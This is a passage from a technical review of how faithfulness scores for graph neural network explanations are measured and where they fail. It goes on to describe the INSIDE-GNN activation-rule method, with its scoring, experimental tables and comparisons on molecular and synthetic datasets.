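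Papers also use different names for these scores. *QGShap* (2025) uses "Fidelity-minus" for the effect of removing the top-ranked nodes, and *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* describes Fidelity+ as a measure of how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction. With the names swapped, the 20-node graph would appear to have a Fidelity+ of 0.1 and a Fidelity− of 0.6, and its explanation would look bad.

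Other papers count how often the predicted class changes. If there are two classes, removing the mask from the 20-node graph flips the prediction and keeping only the mask preserves it, so Fidelity+ is 1 and Fidelity− is 0. *GInX-Eval* (2023) takes the absolute difference in the probability of the true class. This matters when the mask alone gives a higher probability than the full graph. The signed Fidelity− is then negative, which counts as excellent, but the absolute version counts the difference as an error.

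### Graphs unlike anything in training

All of these scores assume that the network responds sensibly to a graph with parts missing. In the worked case, the 0.8 comes from a graph of four nodes, and the network may never have seen one that small. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, using the Mutagen dataset, which they call MUTAG. A nitro group has only two bonds, far fewer than a typical molecule. If the network gives the nitro group alone a low probability of being mutagenic, the group may not matter, or the network may be unable to handle such a small graph.

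In one molecule, removing the chemical group that supposedly decides the class lowered the predicted probability by 0.62 (Fidelity+), which looks right, but keeping only that group also lowered it, by 0.63 (Fidelity−). A deliberately wrong mask, ten edits away from the correct one, scored better on both measures, with a Fidelity+ of 0.70 and a Fidelity− of −0.03.

A constructed example from the same work shows that the problem does not depend on the quirks of a trained network. Every input is a random graph on $n$ nodes, and some inputs also contain a ring through all the nodes. The classifier outputs 1 if the graph contains the ring and has at least a certain number of edges. Practically every input has enough edges, so only the ring separates the classes. But the ring alone has too few edges, so the classifier outputs 0 for it, and keeping only the ring lowers the probability of class 1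 as much as deleting the ring does.

Fidelity− could be considered correct here, since the classifier does check the number of edges and the score reveals this. Whether the score is wrong depends on which behaviour we want to explain. To describe what the classifier does on all possible graphs, we must include the edge count. People who use it on ordinary inputs can ignore the count, and that includes most people who explain a molecule classifier.

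### Deleting only a few edges

Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to make smaller changes, so that the altered graphs still resemble the training data. They compute the robust version of Fidelity+ as follows:

1. Delete each edge of the mask with probability $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and leave the rest of the graph alone.
2. Run the network and record the fall in the probability of the class.
3. Repeat 50 times and take the average.

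The robust Fidelity− keeps the entire mask and keeps each edge outside it with probability $\alpha_2 = 0.9$. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ recovers the original scores. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, the graph never changes, so there is no distribution shift, but the scores are uninformative.

To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues started from masks they considered correct and gradually corrupted them by removing up to 90% of the correct edges and adding up to 90% of the other edges. A good score should get worse as the edit distance to the correct mask grows. The table gives the rank correlation between score and edit distance, which should be −1 for Fidelity+ and 1 for Fidelity−. GCN is the graph convolutional network, and GIN is the graph isomorphism network, a more expressive type that passes the neighbours' sum through a small neural network.

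| Network and dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
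| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The robust scores are nearly perfect in seven of the eight rows. The original scores work about as well for the GIN on MUTAG and nearly as well on BA-2motifs, but they are almost useless for the GCN on MUTAG. So how much distribution shift harms the original scores depends heavily on the network, even for the same molecules.

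The deletion rate $\alpha_1$ has to stay low, because on Tree-Cycles the correlation for robust Fidelity+ turned positive once $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.2. But a low rate rarely deletes both bonds of a two-bond mask. At a rate of 0.1, both survive in 81% of the samples, one survives in 18% and neither in 1%. Robust Fidelity+ is therefore close to a scaled-down sum of occlusion scores, and like them it undervalues parts of a graph that can substitute for each other. Suppose the mask covers both nitro groups in the earlier molecule, and breaking either bond in a group disables that group. The original Fidelity+ deletes both groups, and the prediction collapses. In the robust version, only about 4% of the samples disable both groups, so the mask gets almost no credit for containing everything that matters.

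Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores still ignore the size of the mask. The repeated runs take longer, about 300 seconds instead of 57 for the GCN on MUTAG, but this is a small drawback.

As Zheng and colleagues describe it, *GInX-Eval* removes edges and then fine-tunes the network on what is left, so truncated graphs are no longer unlike its training data. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the score applies to a different network from the one that made the prediction.

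### Planted motifs

The edit distances in that table require a correct mask. For synthetic data, researchers get one by planting a small pattern, called a motif, that determines the class. BA-2motifs has 1,000 random graphs, half with a "house" attached and half with a ring of five nodes. Tree-Cycles is a binary tree with 80 rings attached, and Tree-Grid is a binary tree with three-by-three grids attached; the task in both is to classify nodes. An explainer does well if it scores the motif's edges higher than the other edges. For molecules, researchers treat NH₂ and NO₂ groups as if they were planted motifs.

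The weakness of this test is that the network may not use the motif planted in the data. Faber and colleagues (2021) make this criticism in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, and their code provides three test tasks, named infection, community and saturation.

BA-2motifs shows how the mismatch can arise. The house is a ring of five nodes with one extra edge, which forms the bottom of the roof. A network could recognise the extra edge and answer "ring" whenever it is absent. The faithful explanation for a house would then be that one edge rather than all six, and a ring would have no edge to mark, because the prediction would depend on the edge's absence. All nodes in this dataset have the same features, and message-passing networks cannot in general measure the length of a cycle, so a GNN is more likely to react to the extra edge through the degrees of its two endpoints than to recognise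 the house as a shape. An explainer that correctly reported any of this would get a lower score.

There is direct evidence that accurate networks learn something other than the planted motif. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) examined a network trained to recognise graphs with a planted house, and found other motifs that made the network assign a large portion of graphs without a house to the house class. In *Perturb More, Trap More* (2020), GNNExplainer agreed with the planted motifs better than a gradient method on every dataset, but the gradient method's subgraphs preserved the network's output better on Tree-Cycles.

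The odd row in Zheng and colleagues' table, for the GIN on Tree-Grid, may be another case. Masks with less of the grid did better on every score. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on node classification, but it classified 97% of the test nodes correctly, more than the GCN did. It seems at least as likely that the GIN uses something other than the complete grid, in which case the scores are right and the supposed ground truth is wrong. The table can't settle this, because it rests on the assumption that both networks use the motifs.

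High accuracy doesn't justify that assumption either. Zheng and colleagues define an ideal explanation as a small subgraph such that, once we know the graph contains it, the rest of the graph carries almost no information about the prediction. They prove that if a motif explains a two-class task in this sense and the lowest achievable error is small, then it also explains the predictions of any classifier whose error is close to that minimum. This follows because an accurate classifier's output nearly equals the class, which the motif determines. The theorem applies to any accurate network, whether it recognises houses or checks degrees. It concerns which parts of the data predict the output, and several parts can do so equally well.

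The hand-built networks of Matuszek and colleagues avoid the problem because the rule is in the weights and not just in the data. The drawback is that these networks were not trained.

### Which deletions, and how many

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, begin from a strict definition. A mask is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph affects the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the mask does. It is strictly faithful if it is both. Nobody can try every change, so practical scores average over some of them:

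$$\text{Suf}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_M}\big[\Delta(G, G')\big], \qquad \text{Nec}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[\Delta(G, G')\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how much the output differs between the original graph $G$ and the altered graph $G'$. The distribution $p_M$ produces altered graphs that keep the mask, and $p_C$ produces ones that keep everything else. Fidelity−, Fidelity+ and their robust versions all fit this format, with different choices of $\Delta$ and the permitted changes.

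These choices can decide the result. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks and graphs, changing only the distribution can move a score across its entire possible range. The effect was smaller in practice. They scored the built-in explanations of three networks on a synthetic dataset. When the altered graphs could take their unmasked part from another graph, the network LECI led with 81 points to 78 for the network GSAT. When the only alteration was deleting random edges outside the mask, GSAT led with 84 to 82. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, so the experiment shows that such rankings are fragile, but not which network is better.

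A second proof concerns masks padded with irrelevant edges. Suppose only one edge in a mask matters. Robust Fidelity+ deletes each edge with a fixed probability, such as 0.3, so it deletes the important edge in 30% of the samples whether the mask has two edges or ten. Padding doesn't affect the original Fidelity+ either, because it deletes the entire mask. Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges, set from the average graph size in the dataset. If that number is one, a sample removes the important edge with probability 1/2 from a mask of two edges and 1/10 from a mask of ten, so padding lowers the score.

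Enlarging GSAT's masks from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% raised Robust Fidelity+ only from 18 to 21 points, but lowered the new necessity score from 54 to 34.

Their most surprising result is that a perfectly faithful explanation can be worthless, because anyone can write it down without looking at the trained weights. To match the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, a GNN must be injective, meaning that it never loses information when it combines messages. In such a network with $L$ layers, every node within $L$ steps of a given node affects that node's output at least slightly. The only strictly faithful explanation of a node's class is therefore its complete ego-graph of radius $L$, and for a graph's class it is the whole graph.

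The proof doesn't apply to the plain graph convolutional network, which is not injective, as graph A and its doubled version show. The proof's general lesson still applies, because most atoms in a trained network's input will have some tiny effect on the output. A useful explanation has to leave out small effects, so faithfulness is a matter of degree and we have to choose a score to measure it.

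### Networks with built-in explanations

Self-explainable GNNs try to guarantee faithfulness by design. A detector selects a subgraph, and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph, which is also the explanation. In practice the guarantee is weak. Azzolin and colleagues combined sufficiency and necessity into one score, and GSAT's explanations scored only 35 out of 100 on a synthetic dataset where the model classified every test graph correctly. They also cite *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that the classifiers in popular designs seem more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations.

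One cause is leakage. Detectors often give unimportant edges a low weight instead of zero, and the final pooling step often covers all nodes, so the classifier still receives information from outside the mask. Restricting pooling to the mask improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. Forcing the unimportant weights to exactly zero helped one design, but it cut GSAT's accuracy on one dataset from 92% to 53%, roughly chance. Leakage also matters for generalisation. Azzolin and colleagues prove that even if the detector finds exactly the part of the graph that stays relevant in new data, changes to the irrelevant part can still change the prediction unless the mask is also strictly sufficient.

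A year later, in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers described a worse failure, in which the explanation has nothing to do with the reason for the prediction. Their example uses graphs of red and blue nodes, plus one isolated green node and one isolated violet node in every graph. The class depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The detector counts the colours, then selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier predicts the class from the colour of the selected node. Accuracy is perfect, but the explanation is always the green or the violet node, and every graph contains both.

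The fidelity scores don't reveal the trick for a mostly red graph. If we keep only the green node, there are no blue nodes to outnumber the red ones, so the detector selects green again and Fidelity− is 0, the ideal value. If we delete the green node, the detector has nothing to select, the classifier outputs 0.5 instead of 1, and Fidelity+ is 0.5, which is fairly good. Sparsity is high because the mask is a single node. We would have to leave the green node in place and turn red nodes blue until the prediction flips to discover the real reason.

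Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to make accurate predictions but give misleading explanations, some of them highly plausible. They then measured how often each score would lead an auditor to reject explanations known to be unfaithful. On MUTAG, the rejection rate was only 4% to 5% with Fidelity+, depending on the network, and 21% to 70% with Fidelity−. A sufficiency score that replaces the unmasked part with that of another graph had a rejection rate of 99% on MUTAG but at most 3% on the coloured graphs. Their own score, which draws on all these kinds of change, had a rate of 94% to 97% on MUTAG but only about half on the coloured graphs. A high score on one test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good, although a low score can reveal a bad one.

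### What a matching embedding establishes

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces conflicts between faithfulness criteria to three choices: what is being claimed about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine them. For a mask, the claim is that the selected atoms drove the prediction, whereas for an ego-graph found by search, it is that the graph produces a certain representation inside the network. We can easily verify the second claim by running the network on the ego-graph and reading off the vector, without deleting anything from a real input.

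How much a match guarantees about the prediction depends on what the search matched. If two graphs have exactly the same pooled vector, the remaining layers must give them the same class probabilities. A near match gives a weaker guarantee. If the two vectors differ by $\varepsilon$ and the remaining layers can amplify a difference by at most a factor $K$ (a Lipschitz constant), the outputs differ by at most $K\varepsilon$. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) uses this idea to bound how unfaithful a mask can be. The bound is small if masking barely changes the embeddings or if the layers have small constants.

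An activation rule specifies much less than the pooled vector does. It specifies only whether some components of one node's hidden-layer vector are above zero. Two graphs can satisfy the same rule and get opposite predictions, because the other components and the other nodes can differ.

The network's output also may not depend on the components in the rule. The central carbon of graph A has the embedding (1.15, 0.33, 0). Suppose the next step multiplies these components by 1, 0 and −1 and adds the results, which gives a score of 1.15. The second component fires when carbon outweighs nitrogen, and a search for it would easily find a carbon-rich graph that matches perfectly. But the score would not depend on that component, because its weight is 0.

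A component that the later layers ignore can still predict the class. Suppose a nitro group activates two neurons, one that the later layers use and one that they ignore. Because both fire in the same molecules, a rule built on the ignored neuron would be just as accurate as one built on the used neuron, and a search would return the same nitro group for it. The ego-graph would correctly show what matters in the molecule, but only because the used neuron passes the information on.

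*Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (2022) found neurons in trained GNNs that detect a recognisable concept but contribute little to predictions, and neurons that count in favour of both classes. In a network trained on MUTAG, at least three neurons acted more or less as NO₂ detectors.

One way to relate a pattern to the prediction is to find the atoms that produce the pattern in a real molecule, use them as a mask and compute Fidelity+. This measures how much the prediction depends on those atoms, but not whether it depends on the pattern. Removing a nitro group changes the activation of every neuron that responds to it, so if the probability fell sharply, a neuron with no effect on the prediction would score as high as the one that caused the fall.

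### Silencing the neurons

To find out whether a decision depends on a pattern, we have to change the pattern. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey of methods for all kinds of neural networks, distinguishes experiments that change the input and measure a neuron from experiments that change the neuron and measure the output. Searching for an ego-graph is an experiment of the first kind. Experiments of the second kind are usually ablations, which set a neuron's output to zero while the network runs.

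For an activation rule with components $S$ in layer $\ell$ and class $c$, the test could go like this:

1. Run the network on a graph up to layer $\ell$ and find the nodes $V_S$ at which all components in $S$ are above zero.
2. Set those components to zero at those nodes and leave all other values alone.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the new probability of class $c$.
4. Repeat for all graphs that contain the pattern, and average the fall in probability:

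$$\text{Effect}(S, c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f(G_i)_c - f\big(G_i \mid h^{\ell}_{v,k} = 0 \text{ for } v \in V_S,\ k \in S\big)_c\Big]$$

5. Do the same with equally many active components chosen at random, as a control.

Silencing random components is an important control because almost any damage to a network changes its output somewhat. If silencing the pattern lowers the probability of the class by 0.4 and silencing random components lowers it by 0.35, the pattern is only slightly more important than random components.

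In graph A, silencing the first component of the rule lowers the score from 1.15 to 0, while silencing the second leaves it at 1.15. Silencing both also lowers it to 0, so someone who tested only the whole rule would wrongly credit the second component. Testing each component separately as well would reveal this mistake.

A small effect from silencing a neuron is harder to interpret than a large one. If three neurons detect NO₂, the other two may compensate when we silence one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the general phenomenon graceful degradation, meaning that performance tends to decline gradually as parts of a network fail. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) reports that some researchers who study language models therefore group similar neurons before ablating them. For a GNN, this would mean silencing together all the rules that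 lead to similar ego-graphs.

A large ablation effect can also mislead, because one neuron often encodes several concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) handles this in language models by silencing a neuron only when its value lies in the range associated with one concept. Ablating neurons only at nodes where the whole pattern fires has a similar purpose, since it leaves those neurons unchanged at nodes where they fire in other combinations.

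The objection about unfamiliar inputs also applies to ablation, but to values inside the network. Zero is an ordinary value for a component after a ReLU, but it may never occur together with the other components' existing values on real molecules. Activation patching is a milder intervention that replaces the values with those the network computed for another graph. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) recommends ablation mainly as a simple first step before patching. For an activation rule, the replacement values could come from a similar atom at which the pattern doesn't fire.

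Even a clean ablation result would show only whether the model uses a concept, not how, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out. For example, an activation pattern that matters for predicting "mutagenic" could be direct evidence for the class, or it could cancel evidence against the class in a later layer.

The test would take little compute on networks as small as those in the DISCERN papers, since each rule needs only one partial run per graph and a few more for the control. *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* comes close to this test by comparing what neurons detect with how much they contribute. But it is not clear that anyone has silenced a complete activation pattern in a GNN and reported the change in its predictions.

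## INSIDE-GNN: finding the activation patterns worth explaining

Most of the possible activation patterns in a layer have no connection to any class, so DISCERN needs a short list of patterns worth matching before it searches for ego-graphs. It takes this list from INSIDE-GNN, which Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues introduced in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*. INSIDE-GNN runs the trained network on a set of graphs, records which components are active at which nodes, and looks for combinations that are common in graphs of one predicted class and rare in the other.

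### From activations to rules

For each layer $\ell$, the method stacks the activation patterns of all nodes in all graphs into one binary activation matrix $\hat H^{\ell}$. The entry $\hat H^{\ell}[v,k]$ is 1 if component $k$ fires at node $v$. For Mutagen, each of the three matrices has roughly 131,000 rows and 20 columns. The method labels each node with the class that the network predicts for its graph, rather than the true class, because the aim is to explain the network's decisions, including the wrong ones.

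An activation rule $A \to c$ pairs a set of components $A$ with a class $c$. A node activates the rule if every component in $A$ is above zero at that node. The support of the rule is the set of graphs with predicted class $c$ that contain at least one such node, so a molecule with five matching atoms counts only once.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues give a toy example with four graphs and six components. Their rule requires components 1 and 6 to be active, and two of the graphs support it. Component 2 is also active at the matching nodes of the first graph, as are components 3 and 5 at the matching node of the second.

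These extra components matter because the papers treat them differently. In the journal paper on DISCERN, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues require a node's entire activation pattern to equal the rule's vector, zeros included, so the toy rule has no support. In their conference paper on DISCERN, as in the INSIDE-GNN paper, they require only the rule's own components to fire.

The two readings define different problems. If only the rule's own components count, a node with eight active components activates 255 rules, and adding a component to a rule can never increase its support. If the whole pattern has to match, each node activates exactly one rule, and adding a component selects an entirely different set of nodes. The distinct rows of the matrix would then be the complete list of rules with any support, leaving little to search for. The mining algorithm discards candidates on the assumption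 that support shrinks as rules grow, which is true only under the first reading, so the exact match is probably a slip in the notation.

### Scoring a rule by how surprising it is

INSIDE-GNN measures how interesting a rule is by how improbable its activations are given what we already know about the matrix, an approach from De Bie's FORSIED framework for data mining. The size of a rule's support would be a poor measure, because two components that are active at almost every atom form a rule that nearly every molecule supports, and we learn nothing from finding it.

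What we know takes the form of a background model, which gives a probability $P(v,k)$ that component $k$ fires at node $v$. At the start, the model contains only two kinds of facts: how many components fire at each node, and at how many nodes each component fires. The probabilities have to reproduce these totals:

$$\sum_k P(v,k) = \sum_k \hat H^{\ell}[v,k], \qquad \sum_v P(v,k) = \sum_v \hat H^{\ell}[v,k]$$

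Many tables of probabilities satisfy these constraints. INSIDE-GNN uses the one with the highest entropy, since any other would build in information that the totals don't contain. The solution treats all entries as independent and has a simple form:

$$\log \frac{P(v,k)}{1-P(v,k)} = \lambda_v + \mu_k$$

The number $\lambda_v$ is high for nodes where many components fire, and $\mu_k$ is high for components that fire often.

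The information content of a rule adds up the surprise over its supporting graphs. In each graph, it uses the matching node with the most improbable activations:

$$\mathrm{IC}(A \to c) = \sum_{G \in \mathrm{Supp}(A \to c)} \;\max_{v \text{ activates } A}\; \sum_{k \in A} -\log P(v,k)$$

Longer rules tend to have a higher information content per graph but are harder for a person to understand, so the score divides by a description length, $0.6\,|A| + 1$, where $|A|$ is the number of components. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues chose 0.6 to slightly favor short rules. The result is the subjective interest, $\mathrm{SI}$, where "subjective" means relative to the background model.

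Finally, a rule for class $c$ should be characteristic of that class. The method computes $\mathrm{SI}$ separately for the graphs the network puts in each class and takes a weighted difference:

$$\mathrm{score}(A \to c) = \omega_c\,\mathrm{SI}_c(A) - \omega_{1-c}\,\mathrm{SI}_{1-c}(A)$$

The larger class has weight 1, and the smaller class has a weight equal to the ratio of the larger class's size to its own. In the Aids dataset, about 400 molecules belong to one class and 1,600 to the other, so the weights are about 4 and 1. A pattern found in a tenth of each class (40 and 160 molecules) then scores about zero if it is equally surprising in both.

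Suppose a rule has two components, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 at every matching node. Fifty graphs in its own class support it and five in the other class contain the same pattern, and the class weights are equal. With natural logarithms:

1. Each graph contributes $-\ln 0.1 - \ln 0.2 \approx 3.91$.
2. The information content is about 195.6 in the rule's own class and 19.6 in the other.
3. The description length is $0.6 \times 2 + 1 = 2.2$.
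4. The interest is about 88.9 in the rule's own class and 8.9 in the other, so the score is 80.

The toy example in the INSIDE-GNN paper uses base-2 logarithms, which multiply every score by about 1.44 compared with natural logarithms. This doesn't change the ranking, but it can change when the method stops, because it stops once the best remaining rule scores below 10.

The score depends on the difference between two counts, so a rule can rank high without distinguishing the classes well. A pattern found in 500 graphs of one class and 455 of the other would also score 80 if its components were equally improbable. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues did find rules that hardly separate the classes, and they interpret them as general properties of the graphs.

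### Updating the background model

After finding the best rule, INSIDE-GNN sets $P(v,k)$ to 1 for the rule's components at every node that activates it. Because $-\log 1 = 0$, the rule's score falls to zero, and the next search has to find a different rule.

Without this step, slight variations of the best rule would fill the list. For example, a longer rule could add a third component to the two in the worked example. If that component has probability 0.5 and fires at the matching nodes in 40 of the 50 graphs and 4 of the 5, the longer rule initially scores about 59. After the update, only the third component is still surprising, so the score drops to 8.9, below the threshold of 10.

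The update applies only to the components in the rule. If a different set of neurons responds to the same nitro groups, those neurons keep their original probabilities, so a rule built on them can still score highly. Two rules can therefore share no components and still describe the same part of a molecule.

### What the rules capture on six datasets

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues trained a three-layer graph convolutional network on each of six datasets, including Mutagen and BA-2motifs, which contains planted houses and rings. The classes in Aids concern activity against HIV, and those in BBBP concern the ability to cross the blood-brain barrier. DD and Proteins contain protein structures. The method kept at most ten rules per layer and class, for a maximum of 60 per network.

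| Dataset | Graphs | Average nodes | Test accuracy of the GNN | Rules | Mining time | Agreement of decision tree with GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 1,000 | 25 | 97% | 20 | 3 min | 98% |
| Aids | 2,000 | 16 | 99% | 60 | 1 h 26 min | 96% |
| BBBP | 1,640 | 24 | 79% | 60 | 1 h 40 min | 89% |
| Mutagen | 4,337 | 30 | 79% | 60 | 11 h 39 min | 87% |
| DD | 1,168 | 268 | 69% | 47 | 59 h | 86% |
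| Proteins | 1,113 | 39 | 77% | 29 | 2 h 17 min | 87% |

The last column reports a test of whether the rules together contain enough information to reproduce the network's decisions. For each graph, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues counted how many nodes activate each rule, and trained a decision tree to predict the network's output from these counts. The agreement is high, but less impressive on Aids, where always answering with the larger class would already be right about 80% of the time. The test measures only prediction, so it can't show that the network uses the patterns.

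Unlike a single rule, the decision tree includes information about how often each pattern occurs. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues observe that a rule whose presence alone doesn't separate the classes can separate them once we require a certain number of matching nodes. Rules from the first layer generally match more nodes per graph, and the most discriminating rules come from the last layer. On Mutagen and BBBP, no single rule came close to separating the classes.

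### Turning a rule into a mask

To explain one prediction, INSIDE-GNN finds the nodes that activate a rule in the input graph and builds a mask around them. There are four policies:

- The node policy keeps the matching nodes and the edges attached to them. The conference paper on DISCERN calls this AR(node) and uses it as a reference for its own masks.
- The ego policy keeps the complete ego-graph around each matching node, with a radius equal to the number of the layer.
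- The decay policy gives each node a weight that halves with every step away from a matching node, and gives each edge the sum of its endpoints' weights.
- The top-$k$ policy keeps only the 5 or 10 edges with the highest decay weights.

For a rule from layer $\ell$ whose matching nodes form the set $V_A$, the decay weight of node $v$ is

$$w_v = \sum_{a \in V_A,\; d(v,a) \le \ell} \frac{1}{2^{\,1+d(v,a)}}$$

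where $d(v,a)$ is the number of steps between the two nodes. With a single matching atom in a chain, that atom has weight 0.5, its neighbour 0.25 and the next atom 0.125. The first bond then has weight 0.75 and the second 0.375.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report an average gain in Fidelity+ of 231% over the best competing method. The following table gives the probability-based Fidelity+ for the node policy and for masks of five edges. The "Gradient" method scores the input by gradients.

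| Method | DD | Proteins | BA-2motifs | Aids | BBBP | Mutagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSIDE-GNN, node policy | 0.490 | 0.359 | 0.342 | 0.175 | 0.362 | 0.582 |
| INSIDE-GNN, top 5 | 0.276 | 0.069 | 0.353 | 0.160 | 0.271 | 0.450 |
| Gradient, top 5 | 0.080 | 0.042 | 0.087 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.222 |
| GNNExplainer, top 5 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.183 | 0.060 | 0.086 | 0.226 |
| PGExplainer, top 5 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.182 | 0.066 | 0.148 | 0.199 |

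The node policy's scores depend partly on large masks. On BA-2motifs its sparsity is 0.002, so the mask covers practically the whole graph and the score measures only the effect of deleting almost everything. On Proteins the mask covers 57% of the graph, and Fidelity+ falls from 0.359 to 0.069 with five edges. PGM-Explainer, which fits a small probabilistic model to the network's behaviour around one input, reaches 0.096 there with a mask of about 5% of the graph, so the claim that INSIDE-GNN beats every baseline with every policy is not quite right.

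With masks of equal size, INSIDE-GNN still leads the three other methods in the table on all six datasets, often by a factor of two or more. However, for each policy, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues chose from up to 60 candidate masks the one with the highest Fidelity+, the same score they used to compare the methods. This gives INSIDE-GNN an advantage, because the other methods don't select their masks this way. A fair control would be the best of 60 random masks of the same size. Without it, we can't tell how much of the lead comes from the activation rules.

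INSIDE-GNN does much less well on Fidelity−, which it didn't use to select masks. On Aids, keeping only the five-edge mask lowers the probability of the predicted class by 0.770, compared with 0.101 for GNNExplainer. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues attribute the weak results on complex datasets to building each mask from a single rule, and suggest combining several. Another likely reason is that small fragments are unfamiliar to the network. Keeping only the mask changed the predicted class in 80.6% of the Aids molecules for INSIDE-GNN, PGExplainer and the gradient method alike. That is close to the larger class's share of the dataset, so the network may put most small fragments in the smaller class.

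The results also differ between the two classes of BA-2motifs. With the node policy, deleting the mask changes the prediction for every house graph and for no ring graph. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues explain that deleting edges can't turn a ring into a house, because a house contains a triangle. But deleting five-edge masks changes the prediction from ring to house in 84% of the ring graphs, while deleting ten-edge masks does so in only 0.4%. The network can evidently predict "house" for a graph that doesn't contain one. It may treat the absence of a ring as evidence for a house, or it may respond erratically to damaged graphs.

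INSIDE-GNN takes hours to mine its rules. After that, it explains a prediction in 8 to 84 milliseconds, compared with 80 to 240 milliseconds for GNNExplainer and 6 to 20 for PGExplainer.

### Describing a rule in terms of the graph

A list of neuron numbers means nothing to a chemist, so INSIDE-GNN has two ways to redescribe a rule. Both compare the places where the rule's pattern occurs with places where it doesn't, and rate a description by its weighted relative accuracy:

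$$\mathrm{WRAcc} = \text{share of examples covered} \times (\text{share of positives among those covered} - \text{share of positives overall})$$

If half the examples are positive and a description covers exactly those, the value is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$, the maximum. A description that covers positives and negatives in the same proportion as the data has a value of 0.

The numerical version describes each node by its degree, its number of triangles, its clustering coefficient (the share of its pairs of neighbours that are joined by an edge) and its betweenness (how often shortest paths run through it), along with the sums and means of these features over its neighbours. It then searches for intervals of these features that pick out the matching nodes. On BA-2motifs, one rule with six components occurs in 474 house graphs and 16 ring graphs. Its best description, with a WRAcc of 0.24,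 identifies nodes on the floor of the house, which have degree 2 and belong to no triangle but have one neighbour in a triangle.

That description is accurate, but the neurons probably respond to the degrees around the triangle rather than the triangle itself. The description of another last-layer rule for houses fits this reading because it relies mainly on a degree of 2 and a fixed sum of degrees in the neighbourhood. Its WRAcc is 0.224.

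The second version looks for subgraphs. The positive examples are the ego-graphs of the matching nodes, with a radius equal to the layer number, so the description can't include atoms beyond the layer's reach. The negative examples are graphs without any matching node. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues adapted gSpan, an algorithm that lists frequent subgraphs, to return the subgraph with the highest WRAcc.

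On Mutagen this produced several fragments that chemists already associate with mutagenicity. They include a nitrogen with two hydrogens (part of an aromatic amine), a nitrogen with two oxygens (part of an aromatic nitro group), and six carbons (part of a bay region or K-region, which are features of fused carbon rings). Several rules had the same subgraph. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest that the network has redundant neurons, that the rules centre on different atoms of the same fragment, or that subgraphs are too coarse to express the difference between the rules.

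The subgraphs are realistic because they come from the dataset. But this step never runs the network on them. If a carbon chain usually accompanies the group that activates the neurons, the chain can score well even though it wouldn't activate them on its own. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose querying the model during the search, as DISCERN does.

### Faster ways to find the rules

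INSIDE-GNN searches for rules by adding components one at a time to an empty set. It abandons a branch when an optimistic bound on the scores of all the longer rules in it falls below the best score so far. The bound treats every supporting graph in the rule's class as also supporting the longest rule in the branch, and divides by the description length of the shortest rule.

The search also adds every component it can without losing a supporting graph in the rule's class. This saves time, but such a component can reduce the score. If a third component with probability 0.5 fired wherever the two in the worked example did, the score would fall from 80 to 74, but the search as described would still return the longer rule. This may be why one of the rules on BA-2motifs has ten components despite the penalty on length.

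*Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations* (Kamal, Vincent and colleagues, 2022) compares this exhaustive search with two approximate ones. Beam search extends all current candidates by one condition, keeps the 20 best, and repeats up to nine times. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) tries random completions of partial rules, with up to 100,000 rounds per rule.

| Dataset | Exhaustive search | MCTS | Beam search |
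|---|---|---|---|
| Aids | 11 h 14 min | 14 h 24 min | under 20 min |
| BBBP | 13 h 29 min | 5 h 15 min | under 20 min |
| Mutagen | 69 h 16 min | 35 h 10 min | under 20 min |
| BA-2motifs | 2 h 22 min | 37 min | under 20 min |

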